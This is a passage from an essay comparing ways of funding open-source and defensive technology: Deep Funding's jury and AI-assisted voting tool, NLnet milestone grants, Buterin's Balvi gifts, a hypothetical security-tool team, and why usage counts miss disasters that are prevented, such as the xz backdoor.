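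The jury is also less reliable than the design needs. A volunteer on the project, kronosapiens (2025), analysed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of main projects, they picked the same winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed 89% of the time on the more varied libraries. If every pair has a right answer and jurors judge independently, these rates imply that each juror is right about 75% of the time on main projects and 94% on libraries. The samples were small, at 60 and 28 pairs respectively. Jurors who took longer didn't seem to do better.

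In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg found that jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer rated one project five times as valuable as the other, but the funding shares that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times more valuable than a tool called Remix. Combined with the other answers, this gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, which the juror had no way to foresee.

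In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez suggests asking jurors only which project matters more, not how many times more. But without those multipliers, the money would probably spread more evenly, which would let a project gain by splitting into several, as some did under Optimism.

Niemerg built a better voting tool, which gives jurors AI summaries of the projects and an AI's opinion on each comparison. Jurors liked the summaries most. But to produce the opinions, Niemerg gave the AI an existing set of shares and told it to disagree with them less than 10% of the time. For libraries, the tool fills in the shares and asks the project's maintainers to correct them. One model builder in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* expected most jurors to change only a few of the prefilled shares, so relied heavily on them to predict the jury's answers. A model can therefore score well by copying the AI that advised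 the jury, and agreement between models and jurors is then poor evidence that either is right.

Even with the new tool, only about 20 jurors finished the whole process. Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main problem and proposed requiring projects to judge others before they can receive money. A committee of three, including one of the people running the round, decides which judgments count, so Deep Funding still needs trusted organisers as well as careful experts. The organisers don't appear to have published the final payments, so it's too early to know whether the money will reach libraries that other funders have missed.

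### Small grants with milestones

NLnet, a Dutch foundation, funds open-source technology in a much simpler way. Staff and outside reviewers choose the projects. Grants are usually €5,000 to €50,000, and developers receive them in instalments as they complete agreed work. In October 2026, NLnet (2026) announced grants to 47 projects from a call that had closed in April. They included iocaine, which protects websites from unwanted data collection, and new features for KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards. The European Commission helps fund the programme.

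Paying by milestone is a modest form of paying for results. A developer may have to wait a few weeks or months for the next payment, which is much easier than waiting years for someone to judge whether the project was useful. NLnet risks little money on any one grant, and it can support a tool that has no users yet. If Deep Funding's organisers divided its $350,000 equally among the main projects, each would get less than $3,600, even before any money went to libraries. That would be a welcome reward, but one of NLnet's larger grants can pay for months of work.

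Milestones suit new features better than upkeep. It is easier to agree on a price for adding a new type of encryption than for answering bug reports and noticing when something looks wrong.

The Open Source for Science Fund, which supports software for biologists, gives larger grants to tools that already have users. It gathered more than 15,000 data points on applicants' projects and had experts judge the proposals (*Meet Our Inaugural Cohort*, 2026). The experts considered the usage data but weren't bound by it, so they could discount a number that looked inflated. The fund received 423 initial applications and made 18 grants, worth $10.1 million over two years. It couldn't afford many other proposals that it considered strong.

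### How Buterin gives his own money

Buterin helped invent quadratic funding, set out the design for Optimism's retroactive rewards and came up with the idea for Deep Funding. But he chose the recipients of his largest known gifts himself.

In 2021 he held SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency, that was briefly worth more than $1 billion on paper. According to a news story carried by MEXC, he hurried to get rid of it before the price collapsed, at one point phoning his stepmother in Canada to have her read out a 78-digit number from his closet. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities. He then split the remaining tokens between CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks and had shown him a plan covering all the main ones. He did this without a carefully designed mechanism, but a slower process might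 have left him with much less to give.

CryptoRelief later agreed to send $100 million back to Buterin. He announced in 2022 that he would "personally deploy these funds with the help of science advisors", through a new organisation called Balvi. Asparouhova (2023) lists Buterin as Balvi's only key person and only major funder. Balvi made grants of up to $4 million and named its first recipients within two months. Some were building defensive tools, such as EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics.

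In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ETH, then worth about $45 million, for open and secure hardware and software. He planned to spend it over several years and said he was taking on this responsibility himself. His announcement didn't mention a vote, a panel or a matching formula.

Buterin also paid for Deep Funding's pilot, but Balvi's $100 million was about 400 times as much. His inventions mostly solve a different problem from the one he faced with Balvi, so the gap doesn't show that he distrusts them. A community that shares a pot of money needs a rule its members will accept, and a donor without much time or knowledge needs to rely on someone else's judgment. Buterin controlled the money and followed the subjects closely, and the pandemic gave him good reason to hurry.

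d/acc is supposed to avoid concentrating power, but much of its funding depends on what one person notices and believes. Quick personal grants can also leave a tool unfinished. Asparouhova describes RaDVaC, a group that develops vaccines anyone can copy and that raised nearly $3 million from Balvi and other donors. A clinical trial would probably cost about ten times as much, and drug companies have little reason to pay for a vaccine they can't own.

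### One tool, four designs

Dana, a hypothetical programmer, and two colleagues maintain a free tool that finds flaws in open-source software and writes fixes for them. About 4,000 projects use it. The team needs $600,000 a year for salaries and AI computing.

A program officer could phone ten of those projects in a day and get a fairly good idea of whether the tool works. A two-year grant of $1.2 million would cover everything, including keeping old features running. The officer could also set conditions, such as warning a project privately about a flaw before publishing it. Dana's main difficulty might be that Coefficient Giving's AI teams focus on catastrophic risks. She would have to show that the flaws her tool repairs could lead to something much worse than stolen passwords.

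Dana's 4,000 users could impress S-process recommenders who aren't security experts, so she has a better chance than Iris of winning over several of them. But she needs a steady income to pay salaries, and a new panel could cut her grant by three-quarters, as happened to the Center for AI Safety. A matching pledge could be especially useful to her. If SFF pledged $300,000 at a one-to-one rate, Dana could tell the companies that use her tool that every dollar they give brings her two, which would give the many that contribute nothing a reason to start.

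Quadratic funding would also work better for Dana than for Iris, because thousands of developers know from experience whether Dana's tool is good. But the most successful project in the 2026 Ethereum security round got 31.2 ETH, or about $62,000, which would pay for about five weeks of her team's work. The result might help her more than the money, as evidence of support when she applied elsewhere.

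Suppose a retroactive funder promises $500 for each repair that a project's maintainers accept. An investor thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool will keep working and an 80% chance that the funder will pay, and wants a 10% return for waiting a year. To put up $600,000, the investor needs a reward of about $917,000, the payment for just over 1,800 accepted repairs. The reward is roughly one and a half times the cost, compared with 64 times for the speculative research in the earlier example. Monthly payments, like those Optimism made in 2025, would shorten the wait and reduce the amount Dana had to borrow.

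But at $500 a repair, Dana's team would earn more by fixing hundreds of trivial flaws than by spending three months on one flaw that could shut down hospitals. She would probably do best with a two-year grant for basic costs, plus smaller rewards for repairs that independent experts consider important.

### What usage counts miss

Some usage counts are too high even if nobody cheats. A company's test server that downloads a library 50 times a day adds about as many downloads in a year as 18,000 people who each install it once. Users can also include attackers, who run Dana's tool on other people's software and exploit the flaws it finds. A funder who pays by the number of users would reward her for their use too.

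Counts can also favour the wrong kind of project. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one model builder ranked Ethereum projects by how much other software depended on them, and found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's ratings. Jurors gave the highest ratings to finished programs and technical specifications, which no other code depends on. Judging projects by their stars on GitHub, where programmers share code, overrated popular but minor libraries. The jury may have been wrong as well, since people easily overlook a library they never see. A funder should look into such disagreements before trusting either the counts or the jury.

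The most serious gap concerns disasters that don't happen. Suppose a safeguard has a 1% chance each year of stopping an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. It is worth $100 million a year on average, but it has a 90% chance of stopping nothing in its first ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A funder that paid only for attacks it had seen the safeguard stop would most likely pay nothing for a decade, and the safeguard's maintainers would have left long before the decade ended.

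In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. The cause was a back door that someone had hidden in xz, a compression library that a huge number of computers use. The engineer may have prevented one of the worst security failures in the history of the internet, but counts of users or downloads would not have measured that contribution. The library's popularity also gave no sign that it depended largely on one overworked volunteer.

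Funders can avoid part of this problem by staging the attack themselves, as DARPA did with its planted flaws. A funder of DNA screening could place disguised orders for dangerous sequences and pay the screening service according to how many it caught. The tests would have to change every year so that nobody could prepare for them, and a real attacker might still try something the testers hadn't thought of.
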